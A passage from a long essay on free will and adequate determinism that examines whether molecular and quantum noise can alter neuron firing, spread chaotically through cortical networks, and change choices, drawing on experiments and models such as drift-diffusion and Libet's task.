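White and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a motor neuron from the sea slug *Aplysia*. The experimenters measured how closely the neuron's repeated responses matched. The score was 0.54 for a current with a broad range of frequencies and 0.08 for a constant one. When they removed the frequencies close to the neuron's preferred firing rate from the first current, the score fell to 0.19.

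Schneidman, Freedman and Segev (1998) built a model neuron whose channels open at random, and it too responded reliably and accurately to sharp fluctuations in its input. A neuron's firing can be repeatable to within a millisecond even though the neuron contains thousands of unpredictable molecules, which is what a defender of the fourth premise needs.

Neurons in a living cortex fire much more irregularly than neurons in a slice that receive the same current repeatedly. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared the two and found evidence that the spike-generating mechanism isn't noisy in the living brain either, so most of the irregularity must come from synaptic input. Some of that input is meaningful signal and some is noise. Mainen and Sejnowski couldn't measure how much is noise because they had blocked the synapses.

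Even in their experiment, the spikes didn't repeat perfectly. From one trial to the next, a spike would occasionally appear, disappear or shift by tens of milliseconds, and sometimes this disrupted the timing of several later spikes. Such exceptions hardly affect how much information a neuron can transmit, but they matter a great deal to the no-difference reading of adequate determinism, because in those trials the noise inside a single cell changed whether it fired.

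### Tse's magnesium ion

In his book *The Neural Basis of Free Will* (2013), the neuroscientist Peter Tse proposed a specific way that microscopic chance could affect the timing of spikes. It starts at the NMDA receptor, an ion channel that responds to the transmitter glutamate. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the channel's pore. If the voltage rises while glutamate is attached, the magnesium ion tends to leave, and sodium and calcium flow in. The receptor therefore detects when glutamate from another cell coincides with a raised voltage in its own.

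*The Neural Basis of Free Will*, Scientific American's review of Tse's book of the same name, concludes that brain activity depends on the position of a single atom, that neurons amplify the atom's quantum behaviour, and that the universe therefore can't be deterministic. In a clarification the reviewer added later, Tse emphasised timing instead. He thinks the brain works by detecting coincidences at the level of receptors, dendrites (a neuron's input branches) and whole neurons, and that quantum randomness acts by making spike timing random.

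The magnesium block is well established, but the ion leaves the pore and returns many times while the receptor is active, rather than making a single all-or-nothing move. Its random movements therefore partly average out even at one receptor. If the pore were clear for 100 brief periods of random length, the total charge that flowed through would typically vary by 10 to 15 per cent. Several receptors at the same synapse would reduce the variation further.

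Obeying quantum mechanics also doesn't by itself make an atom's position a matter of quantum chance. If a magnesium ion's position is uncertain by 0.1 nanometres, the thermal spread in its velocity is about 25 times the minimum quantum spread, by the same calculation as for calcium. If quantum chance determines when the ion leaves, it probably does so through the surrounding heat, as it would for any molecule in the cell.

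An open NMDA receptor passes a current of roughly 3 picoamperes, often for a few milliseconds at a time. In a neuron like those in Mainen and Sejnowski's slices, which take about 30 milliseconds to respond fully to a change in current, 3 milliseconds of that current would raise the voltage by only about 0.06 millivolts. This would move the spike by 0.06 milliseconds if the voltage were already rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond, but by about 3 milliseconds if it were rising by 0.02 millivolts per millisecond.

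Tse's last step is that a spike's timing affects the cells that receive it. This is plausible, since Faisal and Laughlin note that cortical neurons can detect whether spikes arrive together to within about a millisecond. A 3-millisecond shift could therefore stop a neuron from detecting two spikes as arriving together, but a 0.06-millisecond shift rarely would.

Tse's mechanism can work in a cell that is approaching its threshold slowly, but in most other cases the effect is too small. Even where it works, magnesium has no special importance, because a vesicle that fails to open withholds a whole packet of transmitter, which usually changes the voltage more than one brief opening of one receptor. *Why Evolution Is True*'s "A strange conception of free will" (2013) objects that Tse "simply sneaks in quantum mechanics", because neurons could change how strongly they affect one another deterministically.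 The objection is correct, and the magnesium block doesn't answer it, since a coincidence detector would work just as well if every ion followed a determined path.

### Close to the threshold and far from it

Whether averaging protects a neuron from noise depends mainly on how far its input is from the firing threshold. Suppose a neuron fires if it receives at least 40 packets of transmitter within a few milliseconds, and each active synapse independently releases one packet with a probability of 0.2. The table gives the neuron's chance of firing for different numbers of active synapses.

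| Active synapses | Average number of packets | Standard deviation | Chance of a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.0 | About 4 in a million |
| 160 | 32 | 5.1 | 7% |
| 200 | 40 | 5.7 | 53% |
| 240 | 48 | 6.2 | 92% |
| 400 | 80 | 8.0 | Over 99.9999% |

Increasing the number of active synapses from 200 to 400 only reduces the fluctuation in the number of packets from 14 to 10 per cent. But it raises the chance of a spike from about even to almost certain, because the average number of packets is then five standard deviations above the threshold.

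Larger numbers don't remove the even chance at the threshold. If the neuron needed 4,000 packets and had 20,000 active synapses, the fluctuation would be only 1.4 per cent, but the neuron would still fire about half the time. With larger numbers, though, fewer inputs are close enough to the threshold for noise to matter. Doyle's appeal to the law of large numbers therefore shows that noise seldom changes whether a neuron fires, but it can't show that it never does.

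Unlike the neuron in this example, real neurons receive inhibition as well as excitation, and their inputs are often correlated. Errors that many inputs share don't average out, however many inputs there are.

The fourth premise is therefore a good approximation for neurons far from their threshold, for neurons that a strong, rapid input drives past it, and for spikes in axons more than half a micrometre thick. It fails for single release sites, for very small cells, for the timing of spikes in thin axons, and for any neuron whose voltage lingers near the threshold. Nobody knows how many neurons are lingering near their threshold at a given moment. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so if even one in a million were doing so, noise could determine whether about 16,000 neurons fire.

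## Whether one extra spike spreads through a network

If molecular noise makes one neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't have, the extra spike may fade away, or it may change what millions of other neurons do. The fifth premise of the argument for adequate determinism is that nothing amplifies the remaining noise into a different choice. This premise would be fairly safe if networks of neurons absorbed extra spikes, but in most experiments and simulations an extra spike changes at least the exact timing of later spikes.

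### How fast small differences grow

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a chaotic system follows deterministic rules, never settles into a repeating pattern, and is extremely sensitive to its starting state. If two copies of the system start with a small difference δ₀ between them, the difference after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. For the difference to grow a millionfold, e^(λt) must equal 10⁶, so t is 13.8/λ. If λ is 50 per second, that takes 0.28 seconds. At that rate, the difference doubles every 14 milliseconds, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

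AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two doubling times from recordings of nervous tissue. One comes from the guinea pig inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, and the other from the electrical activity of human brains during epileptic seizures. The table also includes Hawking's figure for the atmosphere.

| System | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea-pig inferior olive | 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
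| Human brain during a seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| Earth's atmosphere | 5 days | 100 days |

The size of the initial difference matters little. When differences grow exponentially at a rate of 50 per second, one that starts a million times smaller takes only 0.28 seconds longer to reach the same size.

The difference between two copies of a network can't grow exponentially forever, because the voltages in two copies of a neuron can differ by at most about a tenth of a volt. Eventually the two copies of the network are as different as two unrelated recordings, and the formula applies only before then.

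It is hard to tell from ordinary recordings whether a healthy brain is chaotic. AI Impacts reports that studies of electrical activity at the scalp have produced conflicting results, because some kinds of noise produce the same signs as chaos. A more direct test is to change one spike and see what happens.

### An extra spike in a living rat

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues studied the barrel cortex of living rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated from recordings inside single cells that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They also found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

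If the neuron has 1,500 targets and they fire 28 extra spikes between them, each target has only about a 2 per cent chance of firing one. This may be why fewer than 1 per cent of nearby cells in the same layer visibly respond when experimenters stimulate a single cell in mouse visual cortex.

If each of the 28 spikes caused another 28, and so on, there would be more than 17 million extra spikes after five steps. Activity in a healthy cortex doesn't grow like this, because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which stop others from firing. Inhibition can bring the total number of spikes back to normal, but it doesn't restore the original pattern, since some neurons have fired that otherwise wouldn't have and others have missed a spike.

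London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must be noisy. Synapses and ion channels constantly add and remove spikes, and if the network magnifies every such change, much of each neuron's voltage is unrelated to the stimulus. They calculated this noise at 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, a substantial fraction of the ten or twenty millivolts between rest and threshold.

This limits how the cortex can represent information. By the earlier formula for timing errors, δt ≈ δV/s, a neuron with that much noise can time a spike to within a millisecond only if its voltage is rising by at least 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts per millisecond. London and colleagues found that such large, fast rises were very rare in their recordings. They inferred that the cortex mainly uses a rate code, in which the number of spikes, rather than their exact timing, carries the information.

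The figure of 28 is a measurement, but the noise estimate depends on a theoretical model of how the extra spikes spread. Recordings from active animals suggest that the noise doesn't always show up in a neuron's output. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from the same region in mice that were moving their whiskers to touch things. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within a millisecond-scale period after a touch began.

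The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would in a Poisson process, where spikes occur independently at random and the variance of the count equals its average. The variance in the mice was often as low as it could be, given that a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike. For example, a neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch has a variance of at least 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a Poisson process. A sharp touch can apparently drive these cells past their threshold so strongly that background noise makes little difference.

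### One spike in a model of the whole cortex

Nobody can rerun a living brain with one spike changed, but modellers can do this with a simulation. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion synapses. They took the long-distance connections from a scan of a human brain, the local wiring from cat visual cortex and the cells' firing behaviour from recordings in rats.

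Izhikevich and Edelman first ran their model for half an hour of simulated time with random transmitter release, while its synapses adjusted. They then switched the randomness off, and the network stayed active even without sensory input. After that, any difference between two runs that started from the same state had to come from something the modellers changed.

After one spike was added in one neuron of the frontal cortex, the total electrical activity looked much the same as before for a few hundred milliseconds, then became completely different. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. On average, the altered activity took 400 milliseconds to move one standard deviation away from the original. Adding a single synaptic input instead of a spike often had no effect, and when it did have one, the effect took longer to appear.

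*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* left open whether a microscopic change would take seconds, hours or days to affect activity across the brain. If the brain behaves like this model, it would take less than half a second once the change has added or removed a spike. Real cortical neurons have many more connections than the 500 or so per neuron in the model, and the two runs diverged faster in larger versions of the network. But the model had no sensory input, which might have kept the runs from diverging.

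*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a similar test with 3.5 million neurons. The modellers ran the simulation with and without an added spike in one neuron of the primary visual cortex, keeping every random number the same. The change reached all the areas in the model within 50 milliseconds. But they counted an area as affected as soon as the spike count in one of its populations differed by one within a tenth of a millisecond, so the result shows how fast the change spread, but not how much it mattered.

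### Networks that absorb small disturbances

Some networks suppress very small disturbances and magnify larger ones. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated networks of up to 100,000 simplified, randomly connected neurons that inhibit one another while a constant current drives them all. The neurons fired irregularly, as cortical neurons do. Yet the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast tiny disturbances grow or shrink, were all negative except one, which corresponds to a shift of the whole activity in time. An extremely small disturbance in these networks therefore shrinks within tens of milliseconds, roughly as fast as it would in a single unconnected neuron.

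Removing one spike had a very different effect. The neurons it would have inhibited fired slightly more, their spikes inhibited others, and the firing rate soon returned to normal. About one extra spike made up for the missing one. But the detailed state of the network diverged exponentially from its original course, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes a second, this is 9,000 per second, fast enough for millionfold growth in 1.5 milliseconds. A real network couldn't diverge that fast, because signals take a few milliseconds to travel between neurons, and the model leaves out this delay.

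Monteforte and Wolf explain the two results with what they call flux tubes. Each possible course of the network's activity lies inside a narrow tube of similar states. A disturbance that leaves the network inside the tube dies out, and one that pushes it into a neighbouring tube sends it on a different course. They disturbed the network in random directions and found that the probability of divergence was

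P = 1 − e^(−ε/ε₀)

where ε is the size of the disturbance and ε₀ is the typical radius of a tube. A disturbance a tenth as large as the radius causes divergence 9.5 per cent of the time, one equal to the radius 63 per cent of the time, and one three times as large 95 per cent of the time. The tubes become narrower as the network grows. With the same number of inputs per neuron, a network a hundred times as large has tubes a tenth as wide.

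Quantum disturbances are tiny, but they can grow before they reach the network, so a defender of adequate determinism can't assume that they will nearly always stay inside the tube. A molecular event can determine whether a vesicle opens, and the network then receives either a whole packet of transmitter or nothing. In Monteforte and Wolf's model, the failure of a single synapse can cause divergence, and the probability of this doesn't fall as the network grows.

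If direct quantum uncertainty changes about a hundred releases in the cortex each second, as Clarke's figures suggested, and only one in a hundred of these changes pushes the network into another tube, the network would switch tubes about once a second. If the thermal motion of molecules also depends on quantum chance, different quantum events would change trillions of releases each second, and the network would almost certainly leave its original tube.

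A network with wider tubes would be better protected. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) develops a theory of tube size. It suggests looking for networks in which many tubes stay wide enough to tolerate noise, but nobody has shown that the cortex is such a network.

### Reliable responses in a chaotic circuit

A more realistic simulation shows that a circuit can be both chaotic and reliable. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex in detail, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Unlike Izhikevich and Edelman, they included random vesicle release and, in some cells, ion channels that open and close at random.

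Two runs of the model started from the same saved state but used different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, their voltages differed by more than half as much as those in two unrelated runs. Synaptic noise caused most of this divergence. Extra noise sped it up only if that noise could shift a neuron's voltage by more than about a millivolt on its own.

Nolte and colleagues then made the model deterministic by using the same random numbers in each run. Adding a single spike still caused two runs to diverge, though more slowly. So did a tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. This can be reconciled with Monteforte and Wolf's finding that small disturbances die out, because the pulse went to every neuron at once, and tens of thousands of tiny shifts can add up to a large disturbance. When Nolte and colleagues disconnected the neurons and replayed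 fixed inputs to each, the effects of the pulse and the extra spike soon faded, so the growth depended on the connections between neurons.

When the circuit received a realistic stimulus, however, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every trial. Nolte and colleagues used spikes recorded in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, while experimenters moved an animal's whiskers. They gave the model the same spikes in each of 30 trials and let the random events in the cortex vary.

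The stimulus didn't stop or slow the divergence. Within tens of milliseconds, two runs from the same saved state were only as alike as any two trials with that stimulus. But such trials are already fairly alike, so in the growth formula the stimulus lowered the ceiling at which growth stops and left λ about the same.

Direct input from the thalamus can't fully explain this reliability, because it makes up at most 7 per cent of the connections onto a neuron in the layers that Nolte and colleagues examined. When they kept the thalamic input but replaced the signals between cortical neurons with recordings of spontaneous activity, most neurons stopped responding reliably. The connections that spread the effects of a stray spike therefore also spread the effects of the stimulus. How well they did so depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. If excitation was too strong, the whole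 circuit fired in erratic bursts.

There is some evidence that real brains also become less chaotic when they receive a familiar input. AI Impacts describes recordings from the part of a rabbit's brain that first processes smells. Activity there is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise.

Other models offer different explanations for how a circuit can be both stable and sensitive. In *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, the neurons with the most outgoing connections tend to have the fewest incoming ones. Stimulating one of them can affect many other cells, but little of that activity returns to it, which helps prevent runaway activity. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, from June 2026, uses the term "variability paradox" for the combination of irregular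 firing and consistent responses, and investigates how visual cortex could control chaos. Its model represents firing rates instead of individual spikes, so it can help explain why responses are stable but can't show what one extra spike would do.

### Whether chaos can amplify quantum events

The idea that the body might amplify quantum events is almost as old as quantum mechanics. In a 1932 letter quoted in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the 19-year-old Alan Turing suggested that the will determines what atoms do in some part of the brain and that the rest of the body "acts so as to amplify this". In the 1990s the philosophers Jesse Hobbs and Stephen Kellert argued that chaos could amplify quantum events. As Bishop and Kronz (1999) summarise their claim, quantum events can influence large chaotic systems because those systems are so sensitive to their starting state. In *Revisiting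 the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, Jedlicka (2017) applies the idea to the brain, where he thinks quantum fluctuations may grow instead of averaging out.

A brain could be as sensitive to small disturbances as ours is in a completely determined world, because chaos magnifies differences but doesn't create chance. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* overlooks this when it argues that such sensitivity, as in the barrel cortex, rules out both pure randomness and Laplace's determinism.

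A constant overlap between quantum states doesn't prevent a small initial uncertainty from becoming a large uncertainty about what happens. Overlap measures how alike two states are, from 0 for completely distinguishable states to 1 for identical ones. In an isolated system it never changes, so two states that start with an overlap of 0.99 keep it for ever. A common objection is that quantum systems therefore aren't chaotic, because nothing in them corresponds to the exponential growth of a small difference. But probabilities in classical physics have a similar property. If two clouds of possible starting points share 99 per cent of their points, they still share 99 per cent after any amount of chaotic motion, even though each cloud may have spread over every possible outcome.

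A better version of the objection relies on the uncertainty relation. Classical chaos stretches and folds a cloud of possible states into finer and finer layers, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow layers of unlimited fineness. An isolated chaotic system therefore stops behaving classically after a time of roughly

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(S/ħ)

where S measures the scale of the system's motion in the same units as ħ. After that, quantum interference can suppress the chaos, and physicists have observed such suppression in carefully isolated atoms.

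But large objects aren't isolated. The physicist Wojciech Zurek applied the formula to Hyperion, a chaotically tumbling moon of Saturn, and found that it should have stopped behaving classically after about twenty years, yet it is still tumbling. He attributes this to light and dust, which continually decohere the moon and so destroy the interference that would suppress its chaos. Some physicists think Hyperion would look classical even without decoherence, but its chaos survives on either view.

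Decoherence is even more effective in the brain. Tegmark estimates that a single ion in a neuron loses coherence in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. That is about a trillionth of the 14 milliseconds a difference takes to double at a growth rate of 50 per second. Decoherence therefore destroys interference long before it could suppress chaos in a network of neurons. Although decoherence is usually used to argue for adequate determinism, here it removes an obstacle to amplification.

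A gap in the chain of amplification would be a more serious problem. AI Impacts points out that if activity at some scale between atoms and behaviour were not chaotic, the brain could average out microscopic uncertainty at that scale, leaving none for chaos at larger scales to magnify. The most likely place for such a gap is between the water molecules and the spike. But proteins and vesicles can pass the uncertainty on without being chaotic, because a neuron close to its threshold can turn the opening of one vesicle into a spike.

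Clarke denies in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* that chaos helps, and simulations by Nolte and colleagues give him some support. Adding a weak source of noise to a strong one hardly changed how quickly their model diverged. Adding quantum uncertainty to thermal noise would probably make the cortex no more variable than it already is.

The no-difference reading of adequate determinism requires more than this, because a smaller disturbance that grows exponentially still reaches the same size, only later. Using the 10-millisecond figure for quantum energy uncertainty, the thermal energy is about 800 billion times larger. If disturbances started out in proportion to these energies and grew exponentially at a rate of 50 per second, the quantum one would be only about 0.55 seconds behind. That could be too late to affect a snap decision, but not one that takes several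 seconds.

### Spike patterns and what they represent

Izhikevich and Edelman offered two opposite interpretations of their result. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only statistical patterns of firing do. Or every spike could help shape the state of the brain and therefore the details of behaviour. They cited experiments in which animals responded to stimulation of a single neuron as support for the second interpretation, but they didn't choose between the two.

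Under a rate code, the exact pattern of spikes can change completely while the signal it carries stays the same. Suppose 1,000 neurons represent the strength of a touch by how many spikes they fire together in a tenth of a second. A light touch produces about 1,000 spikes and a firm one about 1,200, and the neurons that receive the signal respond as if to a firm touch when the count exceeds 1,100. If the spikes occur independently at random, the count for a light touch has a standard deviation of about 32. Two light touches will almost never produce the same pattern of spikes, but only about one light touch in a thousand will register as firm.

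This protection depends heavily on the neurons being independent. If each pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.01 in its spike counts, the standard deviation rises to about 105, and roughly one light touch in six registers as firm. Chaotic networks can produce such shared fluctuations. In Nolte and colleagues' model, the firing rate of the whole circuit also diverged between runs when there was no stimulus. In Izhikevich and Edelman's model, the total electrical activity diverged. But in Monteforte and Wolf's simpler network, the overall rate stayed almost unchanged while the pattern of spikes changed completely.

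A changed spike is therefore least likely to alter what the cortex represents when a strong stimulus drives it, as when a mouse touches an object with its whiskers. It is more likely to do so when the cortex generates its own activity, because nothing outside the network then returns it to the activity it would have had without the change. Much human deliberation happens with little sensory input, so it may be closer to the second case.

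## When neural noise changes a choice

Noise can change what the cortex represents without changing the person's choice. How often the choice changes depends mostly on how closely matched the options are, which psychologists explain with a simple model.

### Evidence, noise and bounds

The drift-diffusion model is a mathematical version of the earlier example of tea and coffee. A running tally starts at zero, moves with the evidence and the noise, and settles the choice when it reaches a bound on either side. The probability that the better-supported option wins is

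P = 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²))

Here a is the distance from the starting point to each bound. The drift v is how far the evidence moves the tally each second, on average, and s is the standard deviation that the noise would add to the tally in one second.

If 2av/s² is 0.2, the evidence barely favours one option, and that option wins 55 per cent of the time. If 2av/s² is 10, the favoured option wins 99.995 per cent of the time, and noise produces the other choice about once in 22,000 decisions. The table adds cases in between. It also gives the chance that two runs of the same decision with independent noise end differently, and the average decision time, scaled so that an exact tie averages one second.

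| 2av/s² | Favoured option wins | Two runs end differently | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.2 | 55% | 49.5% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.92 s |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 0.76 s |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.39 s |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.009% | 0.20 s |

Noise therefore settles near-ties but hardly affects choices with a strong preference. Near-ties also take up to five times as long in this example, which gives a small disturbance more time to grow. Less noise would mean fewer near-ties, since halving s quadruples 2av/s² and raises a 55 per cent preference to 69 per cent. But an exact tie stays at 50 per cent however weak the noise is.

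A single event can matter much less than the noise as a whole. Suppose one extra spike moves the tally by 1 per cent of the distance to a bound and leaves the rest of the noise unchanged. In an exact tie, this reverses about one choice in 200. When 2av/s² is 10, the extra spike is less than a thousandth as likely to reverse the choice. In a chaotic network, though, one extra spike soon alters which other spikes occur. If that happens early enough in the decision, the figures for two independent runs are a better guide to how often the spike reverses the choice.

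People and monkeys respond to added noise much as the model predicts. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) altered a visual stimulus to mimic extra noise in the brain areas that detect motion. Both species decided faster, as expected, because larger fluctuations carry the tally of evidence to a bound sooner. More surprisingly, they were also more confident, which means that feeling sure of a choice is poor evidence that noise played little part in it.

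### How few neurons can change behaviour

The model doesn't specify how many neurons it takes to move the tally. To find out, experimenters have directly activated neurons in animals doing a task.

In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated their whisker-sensing barrel cortex. They then made just one neuron fire a short burst of spikes, about 14 according to Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, and on average the burst induced a response in 5 per cent of trials.

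The effect of stimulating a single neuron varied greatly from cell to cell. It was weak for neurons that were probably excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that were probably inhibitory. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that the rat's brain gives unusually large weight to inhibitory neurons and to deep-layer neurons that respond strongly to the whiskers. Less stimulation is needed closer to the muscles. Knauer and Stüttgen describe an experiment in which a single spike in a neuron connected directly to the whisker muscles produced a detectable movement.

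The effects of spikes don't simply add up, so one extra spike in the cortex could change a rat's response more or less often than the once in 280 trials we get by dividing 5 per cent by 14. In *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021) point out that longer stimulation with a constant current didn't make rats more likely to respond, while an irregular current did. Their simulations reproduced this pattern when the rest of the brain responded to changes in the network's activity, but not when it responded to the total activity.

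Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, varied how many neurons they activated in the barrel cortex of mice. They gave the mice a light-sensitive protein that makes neurons fire, activated chosen cells with a laser, and rewarded the mice with sugar water for licking in response. Performance began to rise above guessing at about 14 neurons, was halfway to its maximum at about 22, and was close to its maximum at about 37. Around the halfway point, each additional neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points.

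The mice's curve has the same general shape as the drift-diffusion model's. One more or one fewer active neuron often mattered when 22 were active, but made almost no difference when 100 were.

The threshold of 14 neurons doesn't contradict the result from single neurons. Dalgleish and colleagues stimulated cells in the upper layers of the cortex, whereas most of the single-neuron experiments used cells in a deeper layer that sends the cortex's output to other regions. They also ran only about 29 trials of each type per session, too few to reveal an effect as small as 5 per cent. The more neurons the laser activated, the more of their neighbours stopped firing, so the overall balance of activity stayed close to normal. The mice still responded, so behaviour can change even when overall activity is stable.

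Both experiments used animals that had learned to detect unusual activity in one patch of cortex. In one test, the rate at which mice responded to activity in small groups of neurons rose from 17 per cent in the first session to 28 per cent in the second, so sensitivity depends on what an animal has learned to look for. An untrained animal that was doing something else might not have reacted at all.

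A laser also pushes neurons in the same direction, whereas molecular noise adds spikes in some cells and removes them in others. The 14 neurons at the threshold each fired about ten spikes, or about 140 in total. If each change were independent and equally likely to add or remove a spike, noise would have to make about 20,000 changes to produce a typical net difference of 140. That may be too many for noise to match the laser's effect routinely, but a tally already near a bound would need far fewer to cross it.

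### Where the variability comes from

Experimenters can also work backwards from mistakes to find where noise enters a decision. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, gave rats and people randomly timed pulses of evidence, such as clicks from the left and right, and had them choose the side with more. If noise built up in the tally over time, longer trials would produce more errors even with the same clicks, whereas if noise came with each click, errors would depend on the clicks. They found that the memory holding the tally was noiseless in both species, and that most of the variability came from adding new sensory evidence.

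A later study of rats, *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, found that the standard deviation of the main source of noise grew in direct proportion to the number of pulses. Four times as many pulses made it four times as large, whereas in the drift-diffusion model it would only double, because independent errors partly cancel. The error stayed the same size relative to the total, so collecting more evidence didn't average it out. This is a problem for any defence of adequate determinism that relies on the brain averaging over many samples.

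People make a different kind of error when they have to combine ambiguous clues. In an experiment that *Noise in Cognition* describes, participants saw a series of striped patterns, each of which gave probabilistic evidence for one of several answers. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* that most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from imprecise inference, or small errors in working out what each clue implied. Neither poor perception of the clues nor errors in selecting a response could explain the results.

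This resembles the result for clicks. In Drugowitsch and colleagues' best explanation, a little noise enters each time a person takes account of a clue, and in the click task noise also came with each new piece of evidence. In both cases the noise enters while the person is still forming a judgement, so it can influence which option they come to favour, which makes it much more interesting than noise that only causes slips of the finger.

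But noise in these models means any variation that the experimenters couldn't explain. *Noise in Cognition* notes that deterministic calculations could produce the same errors. For example, someone might use a mental shortcut that depends on the order of the clues, or let the previous trial influence the next. As with ion channels, a good fit to a chance model doesn't show that chance is involved.

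Quantum chance could matter even if it contributed only a small part of this noise. In an exactly tied decision, where the choice depends on whether the tally is above or below zero after a fixed time, two runs that share 99 per cent of the variance in their noise end in different choices about 4.5 per cent of the time. (For a correlation of ρ between the runs, the figure is arccos(ρ)/π.) When the evidence strongly favours one option, the unshared 1 per cent has almost no effect.

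### Movements with no cue

Participants in the experiments so far had evidence to weigh, but there is none in a task that the physiologist Benjamin Libet made famous. Each person watches a fast-moving clock and presses a button whenever they like. Electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up of activity, the readiness potential, which can begin a second or more before the movement. People report feeling the urge to move only about 0.15 seconds before they move. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision.

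Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the build-up is mostly an effect of averaging. Their model is a tally x with a single bound. In each short time step Δt it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

where I is a steady push that represents the instruction to move at some point, and k is the rate at which the tally leaks away. The push brings the tally near the bound but not over it, so a random upward fluctuation has to do the rest. When researchers line up many trials by the moment of movement and average them, they select the stretches in which the noise happened to be rising. The average then shows a smooth climb, even if no single trial contained one.

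Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before pressing, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction by interrupting people at unpredictable times with a click that meant "press now". If the tally is always fluctuating, people should react fastest when it is already near the bound. The fastest responses did follow a drift in the scalp voltage that began well before the click.

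Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) point out in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that researchers have inferred the random fluctuations from the model but never measured them. They show that a rival model fits the readiness potential about as well and makes the same prediction about the click. In the rival model, the tally's starting point and speed are set at random when the trial begins, and the tally then rises in a straight line with no further noise. If that model is right, the time of the movement may be settled several seconds in advance.

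Bogler and colleagues also calculate that in Schurger's model the steady push contributes far more to reaching the bound than the noise does. The noise sums to about zero on average, and in many trials it holds the tally back. Bogler and colleagues are right that summaries of the model often overlook the push. But in this model the push is the same in every trial, so only the noise can explain why someone waits four seconds in one trial and twelve in the next.

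Later recordings haven't settled the dispute. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip a boring wait whenever they chose. They found that scalp recordings from different trials became more alike before a skip. *Probing for intentions* describes the readiness potential's role in starting an action as still contested.

Even if Schurger and colleagues are right, the noise in Libet's task affects only when people press, because they have already agreed to press at some point. Timing can matter a great deal, for example to a driver about to pull out into traffic. But the task gives people no reason to prefer one moment to another, so it shows what noise can do when the options are almost evenly balanced. Most decisions about when to act are less balanced than that.

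### Why flies turn

Animals turn left or right even without an obvious reason. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs discusses work by Alexander Maye and colleagues on tethered fruit flies. The pattern of the flies' turns over time had a nonlinear signature that seemed inconsistent with simple random noise. This suggested that the fly's brain is unstable and greatly magnifies small differences. Other researchers found that when flies follow a moving pattern with their heads, the head movements vary too much to be explained by the variability of their motion-sensitive neurons. Unlike in the click task, the variation apparently enters later, deeper in the brain.

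Brembs thinks that evolution favoured this variability because predictable animals get eaten. Fish escape by bending away from a disturbance in the water. The tentacled snake exploits this by startling a fish with one part of its body so that the fish darts towards the snake's mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch because they flee at varying angles. Brains can also adjust how variable they are. If experimenters heat a fly whenever it turns left, it learns to make fewer left turns.

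This is a convincing explanation of why animals are unpredictable, but Brembs goes too far when he says that deterministic behaviour can never be stable in evolution. A snake can exploit only what it can predict, so a fish whose escapes came from a deterministic but chaotic process would be just as safe as one that relied on real chance. The flies' turns don't support chance over determinism either, since a deterministic, unstable brain could also produce a nonlinear signature.

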